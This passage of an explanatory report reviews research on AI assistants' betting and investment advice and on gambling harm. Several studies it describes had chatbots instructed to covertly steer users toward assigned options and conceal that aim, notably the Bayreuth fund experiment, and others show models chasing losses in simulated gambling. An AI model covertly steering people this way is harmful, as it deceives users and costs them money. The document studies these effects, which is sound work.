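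These figures are about facts rather than forecasts, but a betting answer usually depends on facts such as who is injured and what odds the bookmaker offers. If an assistant invents one of those facts, its pick can be wrong even if its reasoning is sound.

### When the choice departs from the estimate

An assistant may also estimate a probability well and still recommend the wrong thing. Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, measured the two separately by asking models for both a choice and a probability. Eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, played an investment game in which a bond always paid $3 and a stock either paid $10 or lost $10. The stock was either good, with a 75% chance of paying $10, or bad, with a 25% chance, and the models weren't told which. They made six choices and saw the stock's result after each one.

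After *k* wins in *n* rounds, the chance *q* that the stock is good is 1/(1 + 3^(*n* − 2*k*)). The stock's expected payoff in the next round is 10*q* − 5 dollars, so it beats the bond only when *q* is above 80%.

| Stock's results so far | Chance that it is good | Expected payoff from the stock | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal wins and losses | 50% | $0 | Bond |
| One more win than losses | 75% | $2.50 | Bond |
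| Two more wins than losses | 90% | $4 | Stock |

Before each choice, Zheng showed the model a picture and asked what past events it brought to mind. The 691 pictures ranged from a happy marriage proposal to a crying athlete, and ten volunteers had rated how positive or negative each one was. Zheng told the model that the picture had nothing to do with the investment. The model then had to answer with one word, "stock" or "bond".

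The models chose the stock more often when shown more positive pictures. Zheng sorted the pictures into ten groups by rating and found that each step up raised the chance of choosing the stock by 1.68 percentage points. Multiplying by ten gives the paper's headline figure of 16.8 points. The raw difference is somewhat smaller, as the models chose the stock just under 40% of the time with the most negative pictures and about 52% with the most positive. Their stated probabilities rose by only 0.3 points on the same scale and stayed close to the correct values.

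The sentiment of what the model wrote about the picture accounted for the effect. A language model produces each word from everything earlier in the conversation, and a cheerful memory of a rising share price was still in the conversation when the model chose. Pictures about financial markets had the largest effect, but pictures about sport and weather also had one. A screenshot of last week's winning bet might influence an assistant in the same way, though Zheng didn't test one.

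Ignoring the price was an even bigger problem than the pictures. A player who always took the option with the higher expected payoff would choose the stock in about 21% of decisions, because buying is justified only after at least two more wins than losses. The models chose it in 46%. They often bought a stock when their own stated probability didn't justify it, mistakenly treating "more likely than not" as enough reason to bet.

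The gap between choices and stated probabilities remained when Zheng renamed the stock and bond "Asset 1" and "Asset 2", left out the pictures, or told the models to base their choice only on the probability they had stated. Asking for the probability first didn't close the gap either. When that question came straight after the picture, the picture slightly affected the probability too.

The GPT-5.4 models were less susceptible than the older ones, so current models may do better still. The models also had to answer in one word, so they couldn't compare the two payoffs in writing, as a chatbot might for a user. But the experiment shows that a well-calibrated model can still give a bad recommendation, so a test that scores only an assistant's probabilities can miss the error that costs the user money.

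Zheng also changed the models' training. A copy of GPT-4o-mini trained on invented positive financial news chose the stock 59% of the time, while a copy trained on negative news chose it 34% of the time. Training on restaurant reviews, which have nothing to do with investing, produced a smaller difference, 51% to 42%.

This lends some support to an explanation from Paulo Dimas, who heads the Center for Responsible AI in Portugal. He told Investigate Europe that illegal casinos flood the internet with promotional pages and that models trained on those pages learn to sound like advertisements. The chatbots' phrases in that test, such as "great for novice gamblers", fit his explanation. But they might equally have come from pages the chatbots found by searching the web during the test, which didn't distinguish between the two sources.

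### Biases in investment advice

Training text may also influence which investments an assistant suggests. Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann (2025), in *Biased echoes*, a paper in the journal PLOS ONE, examined the portfolios that language models recommended to private investors. Across four studies, they assessed five sources of risk or cost:

- too much money in one country
- too much money in one industry
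- a preference for investments that have recently done well
- active selection of investments instead of holding the whole market
- high fees

The models' advice made portfolios worse on all five. Private investors often make the same mistakes, and the paper attributes the models' biases to the human writing in their training data. For example, financial news covers American technology companies heavily, so a model trained on years of it may suggest their shares too readily. The researchers tried several ways of correcting the advice, which reduced the problems but didn't remove them.

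An assistant can avoid most of these errors without making a forecast, since it can see that a portfolio holds only one industry or charges high fees. But the paper predates the current generation of models, so its results may overstate the bias in today's advice.

### Models that gamble for themselves

*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) tested what models do when they place the bets themselves. Six models, including GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each started with $100 and played a simulated slot machine. Every bet had a 30% chance of returning three times the stake, so it lost 10% of the stake on average. The models could stop at any time, and given these odds, stopping immediately would have maximised their expected balance.

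Each bet was $10 in half of the games, and the model chose any amount from $5 to $100 in the other half. Every model went bankrupt more often when it could choose the amount. Across models, the share of games that ended in bankruptcy ranged from 0% to 3.1% with fixed bets and from 5% to 72% with variable bets. The models also tended to bet a larger share of their remaining money after a loss, which is known as chasing losses in human gamblers.

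A wider range of bets makes bankruptcy easier even for a player who picks amounts at random, so the researchers introduced the freedoms one at a time. They did this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that went bankrupt more often than any of the others:

| Who sets the stake | Games ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| The game sets $70 every round | 2% |
| The model picks once, up to $70 | 5% |
| The model picks every round, up to $70 | 85% |
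| The model picks every round, up to its whole balance | 80% |

The damage came with the chance to choose again after a loss. Part of the difference, though, is simply that Llama often didn't bet when the stake was fixed. In a repeat of that version, it placed a bet in only 56 of 100 games, so it couldn't go bankrupt in the other 44.

In a second experiment, models chose each round between quitting and three gambles that all lost money on average. Prompting a model to set its own profit target roughly doubled the bankruptcy rate, from about 19% to 36%, while asking it to maximise its reward had no such effect. In nearly half of the games with the target prompt, the model raised its target while playing.

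Lee and colleagues make clear that "addiction" in the title refers to a pattern of choices. They don't claim that a model feels craving or withdrawal.

The study doesn't show that an assistant would tell a user to chase losses. No user took part, and a model can gamble badly in a game while giving sound advice to someone else. The six models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026. The results matter more directly for AI agents that trade with a customer's money, since those agents choose a new stake after each loss. For an ordinary assistant, the results suggest a test in which a user reports a loss, mentions a target and asks how much to bet next, because a single question about tonight's game would not reveal loss chasing.

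An explicit instruction to maximise expected value may be a partial remedy, since it narrowed the gap between fixed and variable betting in every model that showed such a gap. Developers can give an assistant this instruction, though Zheng's results suggest that the assistant may not always follow it.

### Commercial ties with betting venues

AI companies have begun to make deals with the venues their assistants mention. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI is showing Kalshi's World Cup odds inside ChatGPT* that ChatGPT started showing Kalshi's odds for World Cup matches in July 2026. It was OpenAI's first partnership with a regulated betting exchange. The odds were labeled "Source: Kalshi", without a link or Kalshi branding, and users couldn't place bets through ChatGPT. Prem and Kshirsagar report that Kalshi and Polymarket have also announced partnerships to bring their data into results from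 Google, Perplexity and Grok.

Current price data can improve an answer, since an assistant needs the price to judge a bet. But from a label that names one exchange, the user also learns where to trade, and not whether a bookmaker offers better odds or how much the fee is.

The deals don't explain most of the Princeton test's results. The chatbots directed the user to a market in 48 of the 50 runs, which means each one did so at least eight times out of ten. That includes Claude, although the researchers list no partnership for Anthropic. A chatbot can learn to recommend Kalshi and Polymarket from ordinary web pages, which mention them often.

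The terms of a deal still affect what the AI company stands to gain. Van der Beek explains that gambling affiliates, the websites that the KVA certifies, can earn money for each click, registration or deposit. An AI company paid this way would profit whenever its assistant persuaded someone to bet, even on a pick with a negative expected value. A flat fee for data would create a weaker incentive.

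Advertising would create another incentive. *Voorlopig geen gokreclames in ChatGPT* (Noeken, 2026) reports that OpenAI didn't allow gambling companies to buy advertisements in ChatGPT when these reached the Netherlands in late August 2026. That rule covers only paid placements, and ChatGPT can name a casino that hasn't bought one. In the KVA's test during the same weeks, it named unlicensed casinos in all three series of questions.

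## How people act on an assistant's recommendation

A bad pick costs money only if someone acts on it. Chat records rarely show whether that happens because, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes, they capture what users write next but little of what they go on to decide. The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers control what a chatbot recommends and record what people choose. Most of these experiments concern investments, books or political opinions, and people may respond differently to a sports betting tip.

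### The Bayreuth experiment

Greubel and colleagues at the University of Bayreuth ran the two-fund experiment online in April and May 2026. One fund was better however the market moved, so the researchers could tell for certain whether advice had helped. Of the 3,700 participants in the final sample, 2,300 played investors and the rest played advisers or represented a bank.

In each of six periods, each investor received 100 units of experimental money and decided how many to put into an index fund. The index had a 70% chance of rising by 30% and a 30% chance of falling by 10% in each period. Investors saw the two funds' exact fees only after fixing the amount. One fund charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final sum, and the other 6 units and 3%. The first fund pays more to anyone who puts in 66 units or fewer per period, and the second to anyone who puts in more.

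Some investors then chatted with an AI adviser based on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. The researchers randomly chose which fund it would promote. They told it to steer undecided investors subtly towards that fund, never admit to favouring it, and answer in no more than three short sentences. When they simply asked the same model which fund was better, it was right 99% of the time. Its bad recommendations therefore came from the instructions, not from an inability to compare fees.

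Other investors chatted with a person. Some of these people were ordinary participants, and others said they worked as financial advisers. Each earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund the researchers had assigned them to promote.

Without any advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The table shows how many did so with each kind of adviser.

| Adviser | Adviser promotes the better fund | Adviser promotes the worse fund |
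|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Compared with no advice, the neutrally presented chatbot raised the share of investors choosing the better fund by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted that fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. Investors hardly noticed the difference in quality: on a five-point scale, their average satisfaction was 4.08 with the good advice and 3.75 with the bad.

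The chatbot also misled people who would have chosen well on their own. Among investors who put in 67 units or more, 87.7% picked the better fund without advice, but only 48.4% did when the neutral chatbot promoted the worse one. This group had higher financial literacy on average, but evidently that protected them little. But some of them may have understood less than their unaided choices suggest, because at those amounts they could find the better fund just by picking the lower percentage fee.

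People who put in less had the most to gain from advice. Only 28.1% of them chose the better fund unaided, but 74.4% did when the neutral chatbot promoted it. If an assistant had declined to name a fund, most of this group would have chosen the worse one.

Investors could earn only a few pounds in total, and choosing the wrong fund cost them at most about 9 pence on average. Someone with so little to lose may accept a recommendation to save the effort of comparing fees, but might check more carefully with £5,000 at stake. The direction of the effect is convincing, but its size may not carry over to larger sums.

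The transcripts suggest that a short conversation can change an investor's choice. Investors most often sent a single message, and few sent more than three. If people who ask about bets do the same, many will never see a caveat that the assistant leaves for a second answer.

Investors also chose the promoted fund about 35 percentage points more often when the adviser made a clear recommendation, after controlling for the kinds of argument the adviser used. This doesn't prove that a clear recommendation is that much more persuasive than a discussion of both funds, because the chatbot was instructed to steer people who asked for a recommendation or seemed undecided, and those people may have been more willing to follow one.

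### Chatbots and human advisers

The table also shows that the chatbot swayed investors more than ordinary participants did. When ordinary participants gave the advice, the share of investors who chose the better fund differed by 31 percentage points depending on which fund the adviser promoted. The difference was more than 50 points with either version of the chatbot and 44 points with professionals. Only 200 investors spoke to a professional, so it is uncertain whether the chatbot is more persuasive than professionals.

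Greubel and colleagues searched the transcripts for the reason for the chatbot's advantage. Human advisers and chatbots exchanged similar numbers of messages and made broadly similar arguments. The researchers then had GPT-5 mini rate each conversation's persuasiveness from 1 to 9, without telling it whether the adviser was human. The chatbot averaged 6.2 and the human advisers 4.7, and adjusting for these scores reduced the chatbot's advantage from 12.2 points to 2.2. The measure is somewhat circular because the model was rating its own writing, but ratings from Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar results, which makes simple self-preference less likely.

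Merkle (2025), in *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, gave 1,176 people investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional, with real money at stake. Participants followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them. But when they could choose their adviser, most picked the professional. They apparently found ChatGPT's advice more convincing than they had expected. People who tell a pollster they would never trust AI with money may therefore still follow its recommendations.

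Other studies find no preference for AI, or a preference against it. The Ontario Securities Commission, a Canadian regulator, ran a simulated investing task in which people received a suggestion from a person, an AI system or a blend of the two. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* (2024) reports no material difference in how closely people followed the human's suggestion and the AI's. Money Management's *Do consumers trust AI generated advice* describes a study of 600 people who reacted negatively to forecasts when they learned that ChatGPT was the source. The researchers concluded that a forecast's content matters more than who made it.

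The best evidence from real customers comes from *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), a study at one of Germany's largest savings banks. The researchers gave visitors to a branch money to invest in personal loans. The customers first made their own decisions, then received advice and decided again. Some got the advice directly from a machine-learning model, while others got it from a banker who had seen the model's recommendation and had the final say over the advice.

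Customers followed the banker's version of the advice more closely, especially on riskier loans, which left them better off. Yet the bankers' changes hadn't clearly improved the advice on average. Customers responded just as strongly when the researchers described the advice as human and didn't mention the AI. A further online experiment suggested that the banker's involvement made people more comfortable with the advice without convincing them that it was more accurate.

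These results conflict less than they first appear to. The bank's model wasn't a chatbot and couldn't explain its recommendations, so a human name added something its output lacked. The Bayreuth chatbot could answer questions and give reasons, which may have made up for not being human. If so, a tipster who presents an AI system's picks might persuade more people than the system alone, especially on risky bets, whether or not the tipster improves the picks.

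### How a bet differs from a fund choice

The investors in the Bayreuth experiment had to choose one of two funds, and one was always right. A bettor can also decline to bet, and in an evenly handicapped game at -110, that is the best choice for someone who wants to make money.

The investors had also fixed how much they would invest before they received any advice. This allowed the researchers to say which fund was better, but it means the experiment can't show whether a chatbot could have persuaded anyone to invest more.

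For a bettor, that question matters more than which side to take. If someone has already decided to bet $50 on that evenly handicapped game, the average loss is $2.27 on either side, so an assistant that changes their mind about the winner costs them nothing on average. The recommendation costs money if it brings in someone who wouldn't otherwise have bet, raises the stake, or leads to a type of bet with a higher average loss. For example, if the same person puts the $50 on a parlay of four such games instead, the average loss rises to about $8.50.

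Bettors may also be harder or easier to persuade than the Bayreuth investors, because fans already have opinions about the teams, while the investors had none about the two invented funds. Bettors also learn the result within hours and can return to the same assistant for another pick, so their trust in it will probably rise and fall with luck. In Merkle's experiments, seeing interim investment results weakened people's preference for the AI's advice, because the results distracted them from the quality of the recommendations.

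### How wording changes reliance

An assistant can make a user too confident even if it picks the most likely answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o to exam and trivia questions, each with a short explanation, and asked them to judge how likely each answer was to be right. They compared these judgments with the probability that the model assigned to the answer, which ordinary users don't see.

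People overestimated how often AI models' answers were right when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident, even though the extra text didn't make the answers more accurate. For a sports pick, three paragraphs about injuries and recent form could make a 51% chance seem much higher.

Steyvers and colleagues then changed the explanations to open with words expressing low, medium or high confidence. More confident wording made people more confident in the answers. When the wording matched the model's own probability, people's confidence came closer to the model's actual accuracy, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Although the models are old, the finding is about how people respond to wording, which has changed less than the models have.

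Matching words to confidence helps less with bets than with trivia. Three levels of confidence can separate an answer that is probably wrong from one that is almost certainly right, but they are too coarse to separate a losing bet at -110 with a 52% chance of winning from a profitable one at the same odds with a 55% chance. "I'm fairly confident in the home team" could describe either bet. To judge a bet, the user needs both the estimated probability and the break-even probability as numbers.

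The wording of a caveat also affects how much people rely on an answer. In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right, because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers. They still accepted some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

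Zhou and colleagues (2024) found in *Relying on the Unreliable* that the language models of the time systematically failed to convey their uncertainty when not prompted to, which led people to rely on wrong answers.

Showing more detail about uncertainty isn't always better. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of displaying it alongside a model's answer. Marking uncertainty on individual words made people agree with the AI more, without making them better at spotting its errors. Showing it for each relation the answer described made people click fewer links and do fewer web searches, and they seem to have treated the display as a substitute for checking. A single rating for the whole answer had neither drawback in the reported results, and it made people less sure of their own final answers.

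A bettor might read the decimal place in "61.3%" as a sign that someone has already checked the estimate, but it is no evidence that the estimate is calibrated. An assistant can easily produce such a figure without any model of the game.

Links to sources can also create false confidence. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reviews earlier experiments in which people tended to trust answers that contained references, even invented or irrelevant ones, and lost that trust if they checked them. A pick with links to five match previews may look well supported even if none of them contains any information about whether the odds are good.

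### Whether warnings and disclosures work

In the Bayreuth experiment, investors followed the bank's chatbot as readily as the neutral one, whichever fund it promoted, even though they knew that a participant representing the bank could earn a bonus depending on which fund they chose. Greubel and colleagues had expected this knowledge to make investors more sceptical. Companies and regulators often hope that people will discount advice once they know who profits from it.

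However, the disclosure didn't specify the size of the bonus or which fund would earn it. An investor could have inferred that the bank would profit from whatever its chatbot praised, but a plainer message would have made that inference unnecessary.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested a plainer message. The 2,012 participants, all frequent e-book readers, each chose a book to keep from a large catalogue. The researchers had secretly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

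| How the sponsored books were promoted | Share of participants choosing one |
|---|---|
| Near the top of ordinary search results | 22.4% |
| First in a chatbot's list, described neutrally | 26.8% |
| By a chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| By a chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% |

The warning and labels lowered the share by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Given the margin of error, they might have lowered it by as much as 12 points or had no effect. Even a 12-point drop would leave the chatbot far more effective than a search page. Participants who saw the labels still scored only 35% on a measure of how accurately they could identify the books the chatbot had promoted.

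A sponsored book isn't necessarily a worse one, so some readers may have noticed the label and reasonably ignored it. Taking a bet at a worse price is more clearly a mistake. The comparison between the second and third rows may be more useful for betting. Moving a product to the top of the chatbot's list made little difference, while a few sentences in its favour more than doubled the share of people who chose it. If the same is true of betting venues, the Kalshi label that ChatGPT shows beside World Cup odds will send fewer people to the exchange than an answer that recommends it.

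Showing people a chatbot's instructions can reduce how much it persuades them. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults discussed a policy issue with a chatbot that argued for one side. Without any disclosure, people moved 12.6 points towards its position on a 100-point scale. A prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated made no real difference (13.1 points). People who saw both the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim, moved only 6.3 points.

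The plain label failed because at least 98% of participants in every group already knew that they were talking to an AI. Participants who saw the instructions learned something new and argued back more. Half of the effect still remained, even though this disclosure was much franker than any company is likely to write. The experiment measured political opinions on issues where chatbots had been persuasive before, so the reduction could be larger or smaller for a stock or a bet.

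A line such as "AI can make mistakes" under a betting pick resembles the label that failed, because most users already know this. A message saying that the casino named in the answer pays the AI company for every new customer would be closer to the disclosure that worked. But Salvi and colleagues' result suggests that even this message might have a limited effect, since their labels also identified exactly what the chatbot was promoting.

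Warnings about gambling itself have a poor record too. In 2022, Newall and colleagues reported three randomised experiments on "When the fun stops, stop", a slogan that British bookmakers carried in their advertisements for years. People who gamble could bet on real football matches or play online roulette, with or without the slogan on screen. The researchers found no sign that it reduced betting. The experiments didn't involve AI, but they were closer to a real betting decision than a choice of funds or books is. An assistant can at least tell users how much a particular bet loses on average, which the slogan doesn't do.

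### What users believe about their protection

People may also rely on an assistant because they think someone will compensate them if it is wrong. In Britain, a customer who loses money through bad advice from a regulated firm can complain to the firm and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation. This process does not cover investment advice from a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT.

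Some people wrongly believe they are protected from losses if they act on an AI's financial advice. In the FCA's July 2026 survey of young investors, 44% believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated, and about a third thought they could get compensation if the AI's advice went wrong, even though 73% knew that AI can give inaccurate information.

A larger survey asked about a specific case. For the FCA's *AI Consumer Research* (2026), the research company Yonder questioned 5,026 British adults with bank accounts in April 2026. It asked what they could do if something went wrong after they used a tool such as ChatGPT or Gemini for advice about investment options:

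| Answer | All consumers | People who use AI for personal finance |
|---|---|---|
| No formal route exists (correct) | 40% | 39% |
| At least one formal route exists (wrong) | 21% | 41% |
| Don't know | 39% | 20% |

In one survey, people who use AI for their finances were no more likely than everyone else to be right about whether they were protected, but they were twice as likely to be wrong. Believing they are protected may make people more willing to use AI for money, or people who are comfortable with AI may assume that such a widely used product must come with protection. One survey isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

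People who trust AI to be honest are also more likely to believe, mistakenly, that they can complain if its advice goes wrong. Among people who use AI at least monthly, 39% of those who trusted it to admit ignorance or avoid misleading them believed this, compared with 18% of those who trusted it to do neither. A confident recommendation is more dangerous to people with this trust, because they are less likely to doubt it and more likely to think they are protected if it is wrong.

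The survey also asked what people did after AI helped them shop for a financial product. Of those who had used it for shares, funds or other investments, 78% said they compared its advice with other information, and 18% said they followed its suggestion. They appear far more cautious than the Bayreuth investors. Part of the difference is probably real, because the Bayreuth funds were fictitious and had no independent reviews to consult. But people may also overstate how carefully they check. Some may only have compared one chatbot with another, which offers little protection because popular assistants tend to give the same pick.

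In October 2026, the FCA asked AI companies for clear disclaimers when their tools give financial information or advice, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). The evidence on labels suggests that a disclaimer saying only that the answer comes from an AI would have almost no effect. A disclaimer saying that users can't claim compensation would at least correct many people's belief that they can, although someone convinced by the pick may still follow it.

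## How losses from betting and speculation turn into harm

A losing pick usually costs the user only the stake. Serious harm tends to come from what they do next, especially betting again to recover the money and borrowing to do it.

### Chasing a loss

Suppose someone loses $50 on a game at -110. To win it back with one more bet at the same odds, they have to stake $55. If that bet loses too, they are down $105 and have to stake $115.50 to recover it. Each stake is 1.1 times the total lost so far.

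| Bet | Stake | Total lost if every bet so far has lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $50 |
| 2 | $55 | $105 |
| 3 | $115.50 | $220.50 |
| 4 | $242.55 | $463.05 |
| 5 | $509.36 | $972.41 |

Chasing is dangerous partly because it usually works. If each bet has an even chance of winning, someone who loses the first bet has a 94% chance of recovering the money within the next four. The other 6% of the time, the loss is $972 instead of $50. On average, someone who chases loses about $11 more than the original $50. A gambler who has recovered this way several times has learned that it works, and may keep chasing until a long losing run uses up the money.

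A user who has taken four losses probably wants a confident pick more than anyone else. An assistant that gives one influences a stake ten times as large as the user's first.

University of Sydney researchers studied the betting records of about 4,100 Australian gamblers. They found that people from poorer postcodes bore a disproportionate share of the losses but chased their losses less than people from richer ones. However, a postcode is only a rough guide to one person's finances.

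### How speed adds to the losses

The sequence in the table takes weeks if the bettor has to wait for the next weekend's game before each bet, but minutes if another bet is always available. Some electronic gambling machines accept a bet every 2.5 seconds, according to *Multimodal Generative AI and Foundation Models for Behavioural Health in Online Gambling* (Samsel, Noaeen and colleagues, 2025). At that rate, a player betting $1 each time at a 5% margin makes 1,440 bets an hour and loses $72 on average. Someone whose only bet of the evening is $50 on a basketball game at -110 loses $2.27 on average.

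Sports betting has become faster too. Bookmakers take in-play bets, which people place during the game, sometimes on the next point or pitch. The bettor learns the result almost at once and sees new odds while still disappointed by a loss. In-play odds also change so quickly that those an assistant finds online may be out of date before the user reads the answer.

Near misses may encourage people to bet again. In 2009, Luke Clark and colleagues found that near misses on a simulated slot machine felt worse than clear losses but could increase people's wish to keep playing. Later experiments have often not found that people play for longer, so the effect on behaviour is uncertain. Parlays, which pay out only if every bet in them wins, produce many near misses. In a parlay of four even-chance bets, all four win about 6% of the time and exactly three win 25% of the time.

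### Debt, distress and suicide

When gamblers run out of spare money, some cut other spending, use savings or borrow. The Gambling Commission's *Gambling Survey for Great Britain* for 2025 found that 6.4% of people who had gambled in the past year said they had cut everyday spending because of it at least occasionally. In the same survey, 5.8% said they had used savings or borrowed money, and 5.9% said they had lied to their families. Some 2.7% reported at least one consequence that the Commission classes as severe, such as the end of a relationship, violence or crime.

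Debt can keep the harm going after the betting stops, because the interest and missed payments remain. It also gives the person a reason to chase losses, since a big win may look like the only way to repay it.

Bank records can link gambling to these problems without relying on anyone's memory. In 2021, Muggleton and colleagues analysed anonymised data on up to 6.5 million customers of a British bank, covering up to seven years. People who gambled more were more likely to miss mortgage payments, take out payday loans and later become unemployed. Death rates among the heaviest gamblers were about a third higher. The study can't show that gambling caused these outcomes, because illness or depression might lead someone to gamble and also cause the later problems.

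The same difficulty affects research on suicide. In a 2018 study of about 2,100 Swedish patients diagnosed with gambling disorder, Karlsson and Håkansson reported a suicide rate roughly 15 times that of the general population. Many such patients also have other psychiatric conditions, and people with milder gambling problems rarely receive a diagnosis, so this ratio doesn't apply to gamblers in general. In the British survey, 11.3% of adults said they had thought about or attempted suicide in the past year, and 4.6% of that group linked it to their gambling. The Commission doesn't turn these answers into a national estimate, because totals differ greatly between surveys depending on how the questions are asked.

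### How common problem gambling is

Most surveys measure problem gambling with the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI). It has nine questions about the past 12 months, such as whether people have bet more than they could afford to lose. Each answer scores from 0 for "never" to 3 for "almost always", and a total of 8 or more out of 27 counts as problem gambling.

Two official British surveys use this index and get very different results. The Health Survey for England's *Adults' health-related behaviours* covers people aged 16 or over in England in 2024, while the Gambling Commission's survey covers adults across Great Britain.

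| PGSI score | Gambling Commission, 2025 | Health Survey for England, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 13.7% | 5% |
| 8 or more | 2.4% | Under 1% |

The difference in coverage is too small to explain this gap. Health Survey interviewers visit people at home, and respondents answer the gambling questions privately during the visit. Most respondents to the Gambling Commission's survey fill it in online. Patrick Sturgis, a survey methodologist who reviewed the design of the Commission's survey, warned in 2024 that it might substantially overstate harm (Guernsey Press, 2024).

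In *Three Experiments on the Causes of Differences in Estimates of Gambling*, Sturgis, Kuha and colleagues (2025) then tested possible reasons for these differences on 2,952 members of a survey panel. They randomly assigned people to answer online or by telephone. The share who scored above zero on the PGSI was 4.4 percentage points higher online, an increase of almost half, which suggests that people hide gambling problems from interviewers. But when the invitation named gambling as the subject, the share who reported gambling rose by 4 percentage points, probably because gamblers were keener to take part.

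Each method therefore has its own bias, and the true rate probably lies between the two surveys' figures. The experiments measured scores above zero, so they don't show how many people score 8 or more. SBC News (2026) reports that Dan Waugh, a partner at the consultancy Regulus Partners, accuses the Commission of knowingly publishing inaccurate results that will justify tighter controls and higher taxes.

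The surveys agree more on which products carry the most risk. Wardle (2026), in *GSGB*, reports that both the Commission's survey and earlier health surveys link online casino games, online slots and gambling machines to scores of 8 or more. In-person sports betting was linked to such scores only in the Commission's survey.

About 80 million adults worldwide have a gambling disorder or gamble problematically, according to the 2024 Lancet Public Health Commission on gambling, as summarised in the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2025). The Commission put the rate at 8.9% among adults who bet on sport and 15.8% among those who play online slots or casino games. Users who ask an assistant what to bet on are therefore more likely than the average adult to have a gambling problem.

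### Gambling without serious harm

Most gamblers report none of these harms. In the British survey with the higher estimates, 76.9% of people who had gambled in the past year scored zero on the PGSI, and more than 97% reported no severe consequence. The Gambling Commission also found that 78% felt positive or neutral about their gambling, and 69% gambled because it was fun. An assistant that treats every question about odds as a sign of addiction would misjudge these people and annoy them.

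These figures include people who only buy lottery tickets, so they understate the risk of sports betting and online slots. Among gamblers aged 18 to 24, 10.4% scored 8 or more, compared with 4.0% of all gamblers. Young adults are also among the most likely to ask AI for help with bets.

A gambler's own enjoyment also doesn't reflect the harm to other people. About 43% of adults said that someone close to them gambled, and 4.8% of that group, or about 2% of all adults, had suffered a severe consequence from it, most often a relationship breakdown.

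### Where gambling revenue comes from

Gambling companies get most of their revenue from a small share of customers. *Patterns of Play*, a study described by the University of Liverpool, analysed 139,152 accounts at seven British online operators in 2018–19. The 20% of casino-style gaming accounts with the highest stakes produced just over 90% of revenue. Focus Gaming News' *New UK study finds 79% of online gaming revenue comes from 10%* reports that in sports betting, the top 1%, who each staked at least £30,493 over the year, produced 36.4%. GGB News' *U.K. Study* reports that 85% of online bettors spent less than £200 in the year.

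More recent data show a similar pattern. *New Study* (Rose, 2026) describes an analysis of 926,086 online gamblers in six countries, in which the top 20% of American players accounted for 95% of the total amount bet.

One person can easily afford a £5,000 loss that would ruin another, so heavy spending isn't the same as harm. Gambling Harm's *Half Of Sports Betting Revenue Comes From Problem Gamblers* quotes a World Health Organization estimate that people who gamble at harmful levels account for about 60% of losses. Such estimates are less certain than the account data, because betting accounts don't measure harm directly.

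If people ask an assistant for picks about as often as they bet, the heaviest bettors will ask for far more picks than anyone else. The assistant could then give most of its recommendations to a group in which harm is common, even though most of its users who bet do so rarely and in small amounts.

### What happened when American states legalised sports betting

Surveys can't easily show whether betting causes financial trouble, because people already in trouble may bet in the hope of escaping it. A better test became possible in the United States after the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on sports betting in 2018 and states legalised it at different times. Economists could compare how residents' finances changed in states that had and hadn't legalised it, assuming that they would otherwise have changed alike.

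*Gambling Away Stability* (Baker, Balthrop and colleagues, 2024) examines the effects of legalising online betting, using bank and card transactions from 230,171 households between 2018 and 2023. Legalisation raised deposits with sportsbooks by about $25 per household per quarter, averaged over bettors and non-bettors. Households' net investment in brokerage accounts fell by about 14% relative to other states, while spending on lotteries and online poker didn't fall. Bettors were apparently paying for their bets partly with money they would otherwise have invested.

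The researchers estimate that each dollar deposited with a sportsbook reduced net investment by just under a dollar. Men place about three quarters of sports bets, so the researchers used the account holder's predicted gender to isolate the effect of betting. This method also assumes that legalisation changed men's investing relative to women's only through betting. A boom in share trading among young men could distort the estimate.

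Bettors deposited an average of $180 per quarter. A household that would otherwise have invested all of that at 5% a year above inflation gives up about $48,000 over thirty years. The loss is smaller if the household withdraws some of its deposits, but a modest habit can still do lasting damage without any crisis. Households with little financial slack also saw their credit card balances rise by about $368 relative to other households, and they overdrew their bank accounts more often.

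In *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling*, Hollenbeck, Larsen and Proserpio (2024) used credit reports from a panel of about 7 million consumers and found that average credit scores fell by 0.3%, or roughly 2 points, in states that legalised sports betting. Money's *Credit Scores Fall and Bankruptcies Climb in States With Legal Sports Gambling* reports that the same working paper found a 28% rise in the likelihood of bankruptcy after online legalisation. Bankruptcy is rare, so this is an increase from only about 7 to 9 consumers in every 10,000 per quarter.

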